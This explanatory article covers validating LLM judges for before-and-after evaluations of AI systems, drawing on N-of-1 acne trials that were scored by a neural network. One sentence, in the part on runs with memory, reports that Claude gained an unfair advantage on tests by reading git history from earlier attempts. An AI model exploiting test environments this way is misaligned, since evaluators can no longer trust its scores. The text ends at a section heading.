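# Using a Learned Scorer as the Outcome Measure in Repeated Evaluations of AI Behaviour

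## The question and the terms it needs

A learned scorer is a trained model that assigns scores in place of a human rater. In tests of AI systems, the scorer is usually a language model, called a judge, that grades answers against written criteria. Developers use judges mainly to score a system's outputs before and after a change, and they treat the difference as the effect of the change.

Suppose a team rewrites the system prompt of its customer-support assistant, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. To see whether the rewrite helped, the team collects 200 support tasks, runs each one five times under the old prompt and five times under the new one, and has a judge mark all 2,000 outputs as pass or fail. The judge passes 71% of the old outputs and 76% of the new ones, and the team reports a five-point improvement. What would justify the claim that human raters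 reading the same outputs would have found the same improvement?

The same question has come up in medicine, in a small series of single-person trials of acne creams where a neural network scored photographs instead of human raters. For AI systems, Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, spells out the rarely stated assumption that, as long as the judge stays the same, a difference in judged success reflects a difference in actual success.

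Having people rate every output would avoid the assumption, but it would take a lot of time. If two raters each spend five minutes on every output, one prompt change requires about 330 hours of reading, and the team will probably want to try another change the next week. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes human grading as the gold standard, but also as expensive, slow and often dependent on access to experts. It also recommends several attempts at each task, because a model's outputs vary between attempts, and every extra attempt gives the raters more to read.

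### The parts of the experiment

The outcome measure is the number the team records for each output, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The human reference is the set of human ratings that the judge replaces. Each version of the prompt is a condition, each support task is an item, and each repetition of an item under one condition is a run. Anthropic's guide calls a run a "trial" and whatever does the scoring a "grader". The effect estimate is the estimated difference in mean outcome between the conditions, which is five points in the team's case.

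This layout closely resembles the N-of-1 trial in clinical research, in which one participant alternates between treatments several times and serves as their own control. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, sketch a 42-day example in which one person walks in some weeks and does interval training in others, in the order ABBABA, and has their glucose tolerance measured every day. Because there is only one participant, the sample size of such a trial is the number of measurements. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes that person's possible observation periods as a sort of "population of one", and the treatment effect as an average over periods, where an ordinary trial would average over people.

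Both the N-of-1 trial and the prompt test produce repeated measures, meaning several outcomes from the same source, which tend to be similar. If one of the 200 tasks involves an awkward refund rule, most of its ten outputs may fail whichever prompt is used. The UK AI Security Institute describes evaluation data as nested because repetitions fall within items, items fall within subject areas, and several models often answer the same items. An analysis that treats the team's 2,000 scores as independent misjudges how much the team knows.

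A mixed model is a regression that takes the grouping into account. For the prompt test the simplest one is

$$Y_{icr} = \alpha + \delta X_c + u_i + \varepsilon_{icr}$$

where $Y_{icr}$ is the score of run $r$ of item $i$ under condition $c$, and $X_c$ is 0 for the old prompt and 1 for the new one. The constant $\alpha$ is the average score under the old prompt. The coefficient $\delta$ is the amount by which the new prompt shifts that average, and its estimated value is the effect estimate. The term $u_i$ is the item's own departure from the average, well below zero for the awkward refund task and above zero for an easy one. Whatever remains, chiefly the variation from one run to the next, goes into $\varepsilon_{icr}$.

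Statisticians call $\alpha$ and $\delta$ fixed effects because each is a single unknown number. They call $u_i$ a random effect because they treat the items' departures as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero, and estimate its width. Another name for $u_i$ is a random intercept, because it raises or lowers the whole line for an item. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defence testing, where a random intercept can account for day-to-day swings in a system's performance so that analysts can generalise beyond the few days they tested.

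One richer version lets the prompt help some items more than others. Another handles pass-or-fail scores by modelling the odds of a pass. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fitted models of this second type to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguished accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all the questions that might have been in the set. The support team would need the same distinction, because a five-point difference on these 200 tasks may not be a five-point difference on support work in general.

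When every item has the same number of runs under each prompt, the estimate of $\delta$ in the equation above is the difference between the two averages, 76 − 71 = 5 points. The model adds a margin of error that accounts for the grouping. It doesn't test whether the scores were right, because $Y$ is whatever number the judge produced. Fitting the same equation to human ratings of the same outputs would give the effect as measured by people, which may or may not be five points.

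### Three claims about a judge

A team that calls its judge "validated" could mean any of the following:

- The judge agrees with humans on single outputs. Given the same answer, it usually assigns the mark a person would.
- The judge gives the same average level. If people would pass 71% of the outputs, so does the judge.
- The judge gives the same difference between conditions. If people would find a gain of five points, so does the judge.

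The evidence that teams collect mostly bears on single outputs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes the usual routine. Researchers have people rate a small sample, report a coefficient of agreement between those ratings and the judge's (Cohen's kappa is a common choice), and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone, with the high coefficient as the justification. Arawjo rejects the routine outright. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes a related complaint, that standard validation looks at single outputs or at the ranking of whole systems, while the decision to release a change rests on a difference. (Schultzberg's own concern goes a step further, to whether judged differences predict what users later do.)

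Average level has an exact formula when scores are pass or fail. Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that it fails. Write $\theta$ for the human pass rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity. Then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

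The first term counts good outputs that the judge passes, and the second counts bad outputs that it passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a human pass rate of 63% becomes a judged pass rate of about 58.6%. The two rates can match even when the judge is imperfect, because wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out, so the paper's claim that they match only when the judge is perfect is slightly too strong. For this judge, the errors cancel only when people would pass exactly a third of the outputs.

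A judge can be accurate on single outputs and on the overall pass rate but still get the difference between two prompts wrong. Suppose people would pass 60% of outputs under both the old prompt and the new one, so the rewrite achieved nothing. The judge agrees with them on 95% of outputs under each prompt, but its mistakes under the old prompt are all good answers marked as fails, and its mistakes under the new prompt are all bad answers marked as passes. It then passes 55% of the old outputs and 65% of the new ones. Its average pass rate across the two prompts is 60%, the same as the human figure, but it shows a ten-point gain that doesn't exist. This example is deliberately extreme. A judge that favoured the new prompt's longer or more confident answers would err in the same direction, though presumably by less.

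A judge can also agree poorly with people on single outputs without distorting the measured difference between two models. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) simulated graders, both people and judges, scoring answers from two language models on a ten-point scale. The judges were consistently harsher than the people, and Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient of agreement, was below zero, which would ordinarily be a reason to reject a judge. When the researchers removed each grader's average harshness from the predicted scores, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement was a constant offset, which lowers both models' averages equally.

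In one of Dubois and colleagues' earlier examples, the judge is again harsher than the human expert, and the analysis still finds one language model better than the other. But that analysis estimates a single difference between the models for both graders together, so it assumes that the difference is the same for the judge and the human. The data can contradict this assumption only when Dubois and colleagues add a term for each pairing of grader and model.

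*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, compared the results from two judges. They ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but their average scores were 0.60 and 1.26. In 7 of 24 comparisons, they also disagreed on the sign of the difference between treatment and control conversations. *CoMPASS* explains that one judge rarely gave a zero, which raised its scores in the control conversations and left less room for the treatment to show an increase. The comparison had no human reference, so it cannot show which judge people would agree with, but in those seven cases at most one judge can have the same sign as the human effect.

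### The residual identity

One piece of arithmetic connects the judge's effect to the human one. For any output that both have scored, the residual is the judge's score minus the human score. With pass-or-fail marks it is −1 when the judge fails an output that people passed, +1 when it passes one that people failed, and 0 when they agree. Within each condition, the judge's average equals the human average plus the average residual. Subtract the old condition from the new one and the result is

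$$(\bar S_1 - \bar S_0) - (\bar H_1 - \bar H_0) = \bar R_1 - \bar R_0$$

where $S$ is the judge's score, $H$ the human score, $R$ the residual, a bar marks an average, and 1 and 0 stand for the new and old prompts. In words, the judge's effect minus the human effect equals the difference between conditions in the mean residual.

The identity holds whatever causes the judge's mistakes, as long as the judge and the humans score the same outputs on the same scale and the effect is a difference between averages. In a model that works with odds, it holds only approximately. The left side of the identity is the grader-by-condition interaction, the amount by which the apparent effect of the prompt depends on who did the grading.

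Biostatisticians use the same result for trials in which participants report their own behaviour. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, consider diet trials where people report how much salt they eat and no one tests their urine. The bias in the estimated effect is the mean error under treatment minus the mean error under control. If both groups under-report by the same amount on average, the estimate stays unbiased, though it may be less precise. If advice to eat less salt also changes how people describe their meals, the estimated effect includes that change in reporting as well as any change in diet.

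Schultzberg illustrates the identity with a numerical example. The judge's specificity is 95% for both versions of a system, but its sensitivity falls from 90% on the old version to 87% on the new one. If we take true quality to be what human raters would record, the averages are as follows.

| | Human pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63.0% | 58.55% | −4.45 points |
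| New version | 65.0% | 58.30% | −6.70 points |
| New minus old | +2.0 points | −0.25 points | −2.25 points |

The judge's scores turn a real gain of two points into a slight loss. If sensitivity had stayed at 90% for both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points. Even equal error rates leave the mean residuals slightly unequal, because a version with more good answers gives the judge more chances to fail a good answer and fewer to pass a bad one. For any judge better than chance, this shrinks the measured effect but doesn't reverse it. The reversal in the table comes from the three-point drop in sensitivity. Running more tasks would not have exposed this error because, as Schultzberg points out, a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise.

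Li found a reversal in actual use. On 155 customer-service tasks, an automatic check of the final database state scored two AI agents nine points apart, but one judge ranked them in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that the check ignored. Whether the judge was wrong depends partly on what one wanted to measure, since a human supervisor might also have disliked the habit. Residuals therefore depend on the reference used to calculate them.

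The support team has 2,000 judge scores but lacks the human ratings it needs to compute the residuals. If the team had human ratings of old outputs from when it set up its judge, it could estimate $\bar R_0$ but not $\bar R_1$. Ackerman and colleagues describe the same gap in nutrition research, where validation studies typically collect both true and reported values only under control conditions. To estimate the difference directly, the team needs people to rate at least some outputs from each prompt.

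## The acne trials in which a neural network replaced human raters

The support team has no human ratings to compare with its judge's scores. In the acne trials, every photograph, treated or untreated, was scored by both people and a neural network, so one can compare the treatment effects estimated from each set of scores. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal N-of-1 trials*, investigated whether people in digital N-of-1 trials could photograph their symptoms and leave the scoring to software. They call the trials a toy series, meant to illustrate the method, and conclude that the network and the raters gave similar results, though most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from one of the five participants.

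### The photographs and the ratings

The trials lasted 16 days, divided into four blocks of two days without treatment followed by two days with it. Participants 1, 2 and 4 used a salicylic acid gel, and participants 3 and 5 used a benzoyl peroxide cream. Three times a day (after waking, after the second meal and before bed), they photographed the same area of skin in a closed room with fixed lighting, holding the same phone about ten centimetres away. Fu and colleagues report no missing data, which would give 48 photographs per participant and 240 in total, but they later put the total at 255 and don't explain the other 15.

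Five raters scored every photograph from 0 (no visible acne) to 1 (skin fully covered in acne). They saw the photographs in shuffled order, without dates or treatment information, and couldn't see one another's scores. Because some people use more of a scale than others, the researchers rescaled each rater's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The human outcome measure was the average of the five raters' scores.

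Fu and colleagues call this an expert analysis, but the raters' initials match those of the paper's first five authors, all from Harvard's engineering school. A follow-up analysis from the same laboratory calls them students, and suggests collecting more ratings and using dermatologists' existing severity scales. In one place it also describes the scores as self-reported by the participants, which seems inconsistent with blinded raters. If anyone rated their own skin, they might have recognised a particular day's spots, and shuffling would have hidden less than it seems.

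### A model for photographs taken hours apart

Spots take days to heal, so a photograph taken at bedtime will look a lot like the one taken after the second meal. To allow for this, Fu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's scores, which in outline is

$$Y_t = \alpha + \delta X_t + e_t, \qquad e_t = \phi\, e_{t-1} + w_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score of photograph $t$, and $X_t$ is 1 on treated days and 0 on untreated ones. As in the prompt test, $\delta$ is the effect, and a negative value means less acne under treatment. The second equation describes a first-order autoregressive error, or AR(1). Each photograph's departure from its expected score, $e_t$, is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous photograph's departure plus new noise, $w_t$.

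If $\phi$ is 0.5, neighbouring photographs have a correlation of 0.5, photographs two apart have 0.25, and photographs three apart have 0.125. For estimating an average, 48 such photographs carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

The researchers call this a linear mixed model, but each model includes only one participant, so there are no differences between people for a random effect to capture. The model accounts for the dependence between repeated measurements mainly through the AR(1) term.

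### Training the network

The network was ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. To train it on acne, Fu and colleagues first converted the scores from five raters into yes-or-no labels. A score above a rater's own median became 1, a score below it became 0, and the majority decided the photograph's label. They describe a 1 as "presence of acne", but it means only that most raters scored the photograph above their own medians. A photograph just over the median therefore received the same label as one of skin covered in acne.

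The trained network gave each photograph a probability of belonging in the upper half, and the researchers fitted the same AR(1) model to these probabilities. The two outcome measures therefore have different units. An effect of −0.1 in the ratings is a tenth of the severity scale, while −0.1 from the network is a ten-percentage-point fall in that probability. The residual identity in the previous section requires both scores to be on the same scale, so subtracting the raters' effect from the network's does not give the network's error.

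The researchers tested two versions of the network. They trained the baseline version on photographs of four participants and used it to score the fifth participant's photographs, which were not in the training set. For the augmented version, they added rotated, flipped, brightened and darkened copies to the training set, including copies of the fifth participant's photographs. The effects were as follows, with p-values in brackets.

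| Participant and product | Raters | Baseline network | Augmented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, salicylic acid | 0.122 (0.10) | 0.056 (0.34) | 0.050 (0.61) |
| 2, salicylic acid | −0.179 (0.0009) | −0.123 (0.09) | −0.278 (0.002) |
| 3, benzoyl peroxide | −0.034 (0.55) | −0.092 (0.17) | −0.017 (0.84) |
| 4, salicylic acid | −0.152 (0.03) | −0.013 (0.88) | −0.015 (0.87) |
| 5, benzoyl peroxide | −0.017 (0.72) | −0.008 (0.93) | 0.026 (0.76) |

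At the usual 0.05 threshold, the raters' scores show a benefit for participants 2 and 4. (The paper's text lists participants 1 and 4, but this looks like a slip, since the same paragraph reports that participant 1's estimate was in the opposite direction.) The baseline network's scores show neither benefit, and the augmented network's scores show only participant 2's.

The augmented network's estimate for participant 4 was too imprecise to confirm the raters' effect or to rule it out. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.20 to 0.17. Even if the two scales were the same, the raters' estimate of −0.152 would lie inside that interval. The raters' own result is also fairly weak, because a p-value of 0.03 is no longer significant after a standard correction for testing five people.

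### The correlation across five participants

Comparing which results are significant throws away most of the information in the table. A correlation uses all five pairs of effects. Fu and colleagues don't report one, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Write $h_i$ for the raters' effect in participant $i$ and $s_i$ for the augmented network's. The averages are −0.052 and −0.047, and

$$r = \frac{\sum (h_i-\bar h)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum (s_i-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{0.0461}{\sqrt{0.0580 \times 0.0700}} \approx 0.72$$

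A correlation doesn't depend on the units, so the difference in scales does no harm here. The trouble is the number of pairs. The usual way to get an interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \approx 0.916, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.707$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.47 to 2.30, which converts back to a 95% interval of about −0.44 to 0.98 for the correlation. The data are compatible with an almost perfect correlation between the network's effects and the raters', and also with a negative one. If the correlation stayed at 0.72, raising the lower end of the interval to 0.5 would take about 32 participants. Five pairs are also far too few to show whether a scorer predicts the effects human raters measure across many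 interventions.

The baseline network's effects also correlate with the raters' at about 0.72. Yet Fu and colleagues concluded that the augmented version had captured the treatment effect and the baseline had not. They reached different verdicts because of participant 2, whose p-value was 0.09 with the baseline and 0.002 with the augmented version.

The match in the direction of the effects offers little reassurance. The baseline network's scores gave the same direction as the raters' scores for all five participants, and the augmented network's scores did so for four. But the raters' scores and the baseline network's scores each gave exactly one positive effect, and if the network's positive effect had fallen on a participant at random, it would have matched the raters' one time in five.

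Comparing scores for individual photographs could have provided much more evidence, since there were at least 240 pairs. The paper doesn't report a coefficient of agreement between the network and the raters or among the raters, nor does it give the network's accuracy on the yes-or-no labels. A reader can't tell whether the network detected participant 2's improvement by scoring the photographs much as people did or by responding to something else that changed on treated days.

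### What the augmented network had already seen

The augmented network's result for participant 2 is harder to judge because the network had trained on altered copies of that participant's photographs, with the raters' labels attached. A rotated or brightened copy still shows the same spots, so the network could have reproduced part of the effect found with human raters by memorising those labels.

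Fu and colleagues defend the arrangement as a simulation of a future in which the training set is large enough to contain photographs resembling anyone's. That prediction may prove right, but it concerns a different network. The arrangement also removes the practical reason for using a network, because people must rate a participant's photographs before the software can. Only the baseline version could score someone new, which is the use the trials were meant to illustrate.

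The researchers ran two checks on the augmented version, both using participant 2. In the first, they put altered copies of half of the participant's photographs into training and tested the network on the other half. The p-value was 0.07, which they took to mean that the signal was still there but they had too little data. By a rough calculation, halving the sample without changing the effect would raise a p-value of 0.002 to about 0.03. The rest of the increase might come from removing the overlap, or from the particular split. The paper doesn't give the size of the effect in the held-out half, which would have been more informative than the p-value.

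In the second check, Fu and colleagues shuffled the treatment labels on participant 2's photographs 1,000 times and refitted the model to the network's scores each time. Since a random label can't have an effect, about 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05, and 49 of the 1,000 did. They take this as support for their framework.

The shuffled-label check supports the significance test, but it doesn't show that the scorer is accurate. Suppose a defective scorer subtracted 0.3 from the score of every photograph taken on a treated day, whatever the skin looked like. With the true labels, it would produce a large false benefit. With shuffled labels, the lowered scores would fall into both groups at random, so the average difference would be about zero and roughly 5% of the p-values would be below 0.05. The defective scorer would therefore pass the check, as would one that gave random scores.

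Even as a test of the significance test, the check is easier than the real trial because it shuffles the labels photograph by photograph, which spreads a flare-up lasting a couple of days over both sides of the comparison. In the trial, treatment came in two-day stretches, so such a flare-up could fall almost entirely on one side.

The network could plausibly have scored a photograph lower because the participant had used the treatment. Fu and colleagues gave it "available metadata such as temperature, workout level, etc." alongside each image, and the metadata they recorded included whether the participant had applied the treatment. If the network received that entry, it could have learned from the training labels that treated photographs tend to get lower ratings, and then lowered the score of any treated photograph. The shuffling check would not have caught this. It is unclear from the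 paper whether the entry was included, but the code in the Health Intervention Analytics lab's public repository for the project could settle it.

Temperature and exercise could cause a milder version of the problem if they happened to differ between treated and untreated days. The raters saw only the photographs, and in a clean comparison the network would have received only the photographs too.

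### Whether the human effect is itself secure

The comparison also assumes that the effects estimated from the raters' scores are correct. All five participants followed the same fixed schedule, with treatment always second in each block, and they knew when they were using the product. Treated days came two days later than untreated ones on average, so any steady improvement over the 16 days would have looked like a benefit of treatment. Such a trend can't account for much of participant 2's result. To produce an effect of −0.179, severity would have had to fall by about 0.09 a day for reasons unrelated to treatment, which would have taken it below the bottom of the scale within two weeks.

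In *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the ratings of participants 1 and 2 without using the network. Their first analysis assumed no trends and no lasting influence of earlier treatment, and compared the average ratings on treated and untreated days. The estimated effect was 0.081 for participant 1 (95% interval −0.013 to 0.175) and −0.094 for participant 2 (−0.148 to −0.040).

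A second analysis modelled acne as depending on the time of day, the temperature, the previous photograph's severity and the previous treatment status. It then simulated each participant under constant treatment and under no treatment. Participant 2's estimated benefit stayed between 0.069 and 0.103 throughout the trial, and participant 1 again showed no benefit. The human finding for participant 2 therefore doesn't depend on the AR(1) model.

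The size of the effect is less settled. The −0.094 is about half the −0.179 in the original paper, perhaps because the original analysis stretched each rater's scores before averaging them. Fu and colleagues remark that the augmented network estimated an even larger effect for participant 2 than the raters did. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the human effect can nearly double depending on how one prepares the ratings, and the network's output is a probability rather than a rating.

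The fixed schedule creates a different problem for randomisation tests. These tests calculate how often the other schedules a participant might have received would produce a difference as large as the observed one, but in these trials there was no other schedule. Piccininni and colleagues call the interpretation of such tests ambiguous in this situation and rely on assumptions about stability over time instead of random assignment.

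### A second scorer that used no ratings

The laboratory's follow-up used the same photographs but no human labels in training. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers, here 64, and rebuild the image from that list. As the outcome measure, they used the first principal component of the 64 numbers, which is the weighted combination that varies most across the photographs. It captured 98.2% of the variation in the compressed images.

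They then applied five significance tests to each participant. For participant 2, the p-values were 0.034 from a t-test, 0.092 from a linear model with AR(1) errors, and 0.000, 0.060 and 0.044 from three randomisation tests. Three of these five p-values were below 0.05, and no other participant had one below 0.28. The follow-up presents this as a reproduction of the original finding.

The AR(1) model, the closest of the five to the original analysis, was one of the two that missed the threshold. The researchers found little dependence between successive errors and plausibly suggest that the AR(1) structure did not suit these scores. The p-value of 0.000 is harder to accept. Even choosing four of the eight two-day periods at random for treatment would have allowed only 70 schedules, making the smallest possible p-value about 0.014. The test must have shuffled smaller units, such as days or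 single photographs, which the trial never assigned separately.

There is also little sign that the component measured acne. The autoencoder's reconstructions were blurry, and their recognisable features were beige colours and shading. Participant 4 had the lowest average human rating but the highest average component score, while participant 5 had the highest rating and the lowest component score. The ratings and component scores didn't seem to follow similar patterns over time. Skin tone and lighting could explain much of the 98.2%.

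Despite this, the component singled out the same participant as the raters did. The differences between its treated and untreated averages for the five participants correlate with the raters' effects at about 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.72 for the network trained on human labels. The correlation could equally be −0.77, because the direction of a principal component is arbitrary. A measure with little visible relation to the ratings can therefore match them on five effects about as well as the trained network did, which is a good reason not to rely on the network's 0.72.

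The follow-up also casts doubt on the one effect that the augmented network seemed to miss. Its average human ratings for participant 4 are 0.34 without treatment and 0.37 with it, a slight worsening, whereas the original paper reports an improvement of 0.152. A model with correlated errors needn't give exactly the raw difference, but for the other four participants the model's estimates are within about 0.02 of the raw differences, compared with a gap of 0.18 for participant 4. An error in one of the tables, or a difference between versions of the data, seems a more likely explanation than the choice of model.

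If the raw averages are correct, the raters saw no benefit in participant 4, so the network didn't miss one. The augmented network's −0.015 fits that reading a little better, because that network had trained on copies of participant 4's photographs with the raters' labels. Replacing −0.152 with 0.03 would also raise the five-effect correlation from 0.72 to 0.89. Because one questionable entry can change the main result that much, the comparison can't support a general claim about networks and raters, favourable or unfavourable.

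Fu and colleagues suggested a larger acne trial with longer treatment periods. None seems to have followed, and later work has used either the same five people or artificial data. The dataset *Simulated Images for Multimodal N-of-1 trials* (2025), which accompanies the follow-up, comes from a simulation of 1,000 participants with 56 images each, run once with a treatment effect and once without. The researchers made the images by adding white dots of varying size to existing acne photographs. Because they set the effect, they could count how often a method found it and how often it raised a false alarm. But the method only had to recover a programmed effect from white dots, whereas the original trials tested whether software could recover an effect that people had seen.

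## What carries over to tests of AI systems, and what does not

A support team can borrow much of the design of the five participants' acne trials, but it can't learn from those trials whether to trust its own judge. Each part of a trial has a counterpart in the prompt test, and each match depends on an assumption that may fail.

| Acne trial | Test of an AI system | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | System configuration: model version, settings, tools, hardware | Only the change under test differs between conditions |
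| Cream | The change, such as a rewritten system prompt | It affects the runs in its own condition and no others |
| Patch of skin | Set of items | Both conditions receive the same items |
| Day | Run | One run has no influence on the next |
| Photograph | Output | The output contains what a rater needs to judge quality |
| Five raters | Human reference | The raters apply the standard that matters to the team |
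| Neural network | Judge | Its average error is the same in both conditions |

A team can easily break the first assumption by accident, because the configuration includes the machine an agent runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, five times the memory added only about 1.5 points. Support tasks probably need less computing power than either, but a team that tested its old prompt on a small machine and its new one on a large one couldn't be sure that a five-point gain came from the prompt.

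### What the team can copy

The system in the prompt test serves as its own control, as each participant did in the acne study, so differences between systems can't distort the result. Fu and colleagues also kept each participant's effect separate. The team should do the same for each model, because a rewritten prompt could help one and hinder another. Schultzberg similarly defines the effect of a change as the average difference it makes to one system over a range of tasks.

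The team can also copy the practice of scoring outputs blind and in shuffled order before comparing conditions. A judge can score blind if the team removes obvious labels from its input, such as the system prompt, the model's name, the timestamp and any file name like "new_prompt_017". Scoring each output in a separate call is also safer, since a judge that reads twenty outputs at once may grade them against each other.

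Labels can affect the system under test as well. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that user names, workspace paths and directory names in a test environment can skew an agent's behaviour. If runs with the new prompt take place in a folder called "improved", the folder name could contribute to any change in behaviour.

### Runs without memory, and runs with it

The condition of a person's skin on one day affects its condition the next, and the same is true of most things doctors measure. Daza describes an experiment on how a night of no more than four hours' sleep affects blood glucose. After each short night, the participant slept at least six hours on each of the next two nights to let the effect wear off. This recovery time, called washout, took up two of every three nights.

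Language models usually need no washout. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a model can answer the same question many times independently, whereas people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment. When the support team sends each task to its model in a separate request, the model receives only the text in that request and its weights don't change afterwards, so there is no carry-over, meaning no effect of one run on later ones. The analysis therefore doesn't need the acne model's AR(1) term, which ties each measurement to the one before. Scores still cluster by item, but the random intercept for each item accounts for that.

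Memory becomes a problem again when an agent keeps notes between tasks or when several runs share an environment. Anthropic's evaluation guide reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (a record of changes to the code) from earlier attempts. Leftover files or a shortage of computer memory can also make several runs fail together. In the prompt test, an agent under the new prompt might save a useful note about the awkward refund rule, and the next run under the old prompt might read it. This would inflate the old prompt's score and shrink the measured gain. Running the tasks in random order would spread such notes across the runs without removing them, so the team has to reset the environment before every run.

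A reset is the wrong solution if the finished product will keep its memory. Customers will then use an agent that has worked under one prompt for weeks, so the team needs to compare always using the new prompt with always using the old one. Piccininni and colleagues define a treatment's effect on a patient in the same way. They note that one could observe this effect directly by treating some people throughout and others never, if all of them shared every relevant characteristic, but that even two such people are unlikely to exist. Software can be copied, so the team can save the agent's state, run several copies through the whole series of tasks under each prompt, and compare the results. Each copy's series counts as one observation, however many tasks it contains, so this design takes a lot of computation.

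Copying may be impossible, for instance when the agent shares a live knowledge base with other systems. The team then has to alternate prompts over time, as in an N-of-1 trial, and choose how often to switch. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, work out the best choice for a model in which each treatment affects the current outcome and the next few:

$$Y_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k Z_{t-k+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

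Here $Z_t$ is 1 if task $t$ runs under the new prompt and 0 if it runs under the old one. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the prompt's immediate effect, $\beta_2$ is its effect on the following task, and so on until the influence ends after $K$ tasks. Flipping a fair coin before each task is the best random rule for estimating any one of these effects. Guo and Liang also recommend this rule when the experimenter wants a design that performs reasonably well for many targets.

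Longer blocks are better for estimating the sum of the effects, which is what a customer would experience if the agent were changed permanently. Among schedules that switch at regular intervals, the best block length is about $K - 1 + \sqrt{K-1}$. If a note influences the current task and the next four, $K$ is 5 and each prompt should stay in place for about six tasks. The acne trials' two-day blocks contained six photographs, so they would have suited a cream that affected five photographs in a row. These results assume that the effects add up and that the remaining errors are independent, and the experimenter has to guess $K$ before the experiment starts.

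The analysis also has to include the lagged effects. Suppose the new prompt raises the pass rate by two percentage points immediately and by another three by improving the notes the agent keeps for later tasks. If a coin flip chooses the prompt before each task, tasks under both prompts benefit equally from the better notes. A simple comparison of the two prompts' averages would then estimate a gain of two points, although an agent that always used the new prompt would gain five.

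### The same task under both prompts

A person can't live the same day twice, so an N-of-1 trial alternates treatments and relies on nearby days being similar. An AI system can receive exactly the same task under both conditions. Wang compares this to two students taking the same exam. If they had taken exams from different years, the one with the higher mark might only have had easier questions.

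The gain in precision can be large. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. On a test of that size, the support team's five-point gain would be detectable only with both pairing and averaging.

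The match is less exact in conversations. According to Anthropic's guide, tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the customer. Both prompts can be tested with the same opening complaint, but the simulated customer will respond to what the assistant says, so the conversations may soon differ. The team can hold constant the customer's instructions and the starting state of the account, but the rest of the conversation depends partly on the prompt.

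### Why run order still matters

A model on a provider's servers may behave differently at different times, in which case the order of the runs could matter even if the model keeps no memory of earlier ones. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms. They suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

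Tschisgale and Wulff's own figures make the rhythms look doubtful. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of about $0.26^2/10 = 0.0068$. The six reported peaks have a combined power of 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. The averages therefore varied hardly more than they would if time of day made no difference. Tschisgale and Wulff also tested each of nearly 90 frequencies separately at the 5% level, so about four would have passed by chance.

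There is little other evidence. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable average results from GPT-4.1 over five days, although responses came faster at the weekend. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates in agent tests change with the time of day, but they haven't measured the effect. Slow responses could affect an agent with a time limit more than a model answering a single multiple-choice question.

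Random order is still worth using because it takes almost no effort. A script can shuffle 2,000 runs in an instant, whereas a patient would find it hard to switch creams at random several times a day. Piccininni and colleagues show that a fixed schedule gives a valid estimate as long as the outcome under each treatment is stable over time. If the outcome isn't stable but there is no carry-over, a suitable random schedule makes the difference in averages correct on average across the possible schedules. For example, if the team ran every old-prompt task on Monday and every new-prompt task on Tuesday, a server problem on Monday would look like a benefit of the new prompt. If the team shuffled the runs, the problem would affect both prompts about equally.

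The team can also check for instability by testing, for each prompt separately, whether scores change over time. Piccininni and colleagues did this with the acne ratings of participants 1 and 2 and found no significant trend, but they warn that the test can easily miss one. They had only 24 photographs per condition, whereas the support team has 1,000 runs per prompt.

### How a judge differs from the acne network

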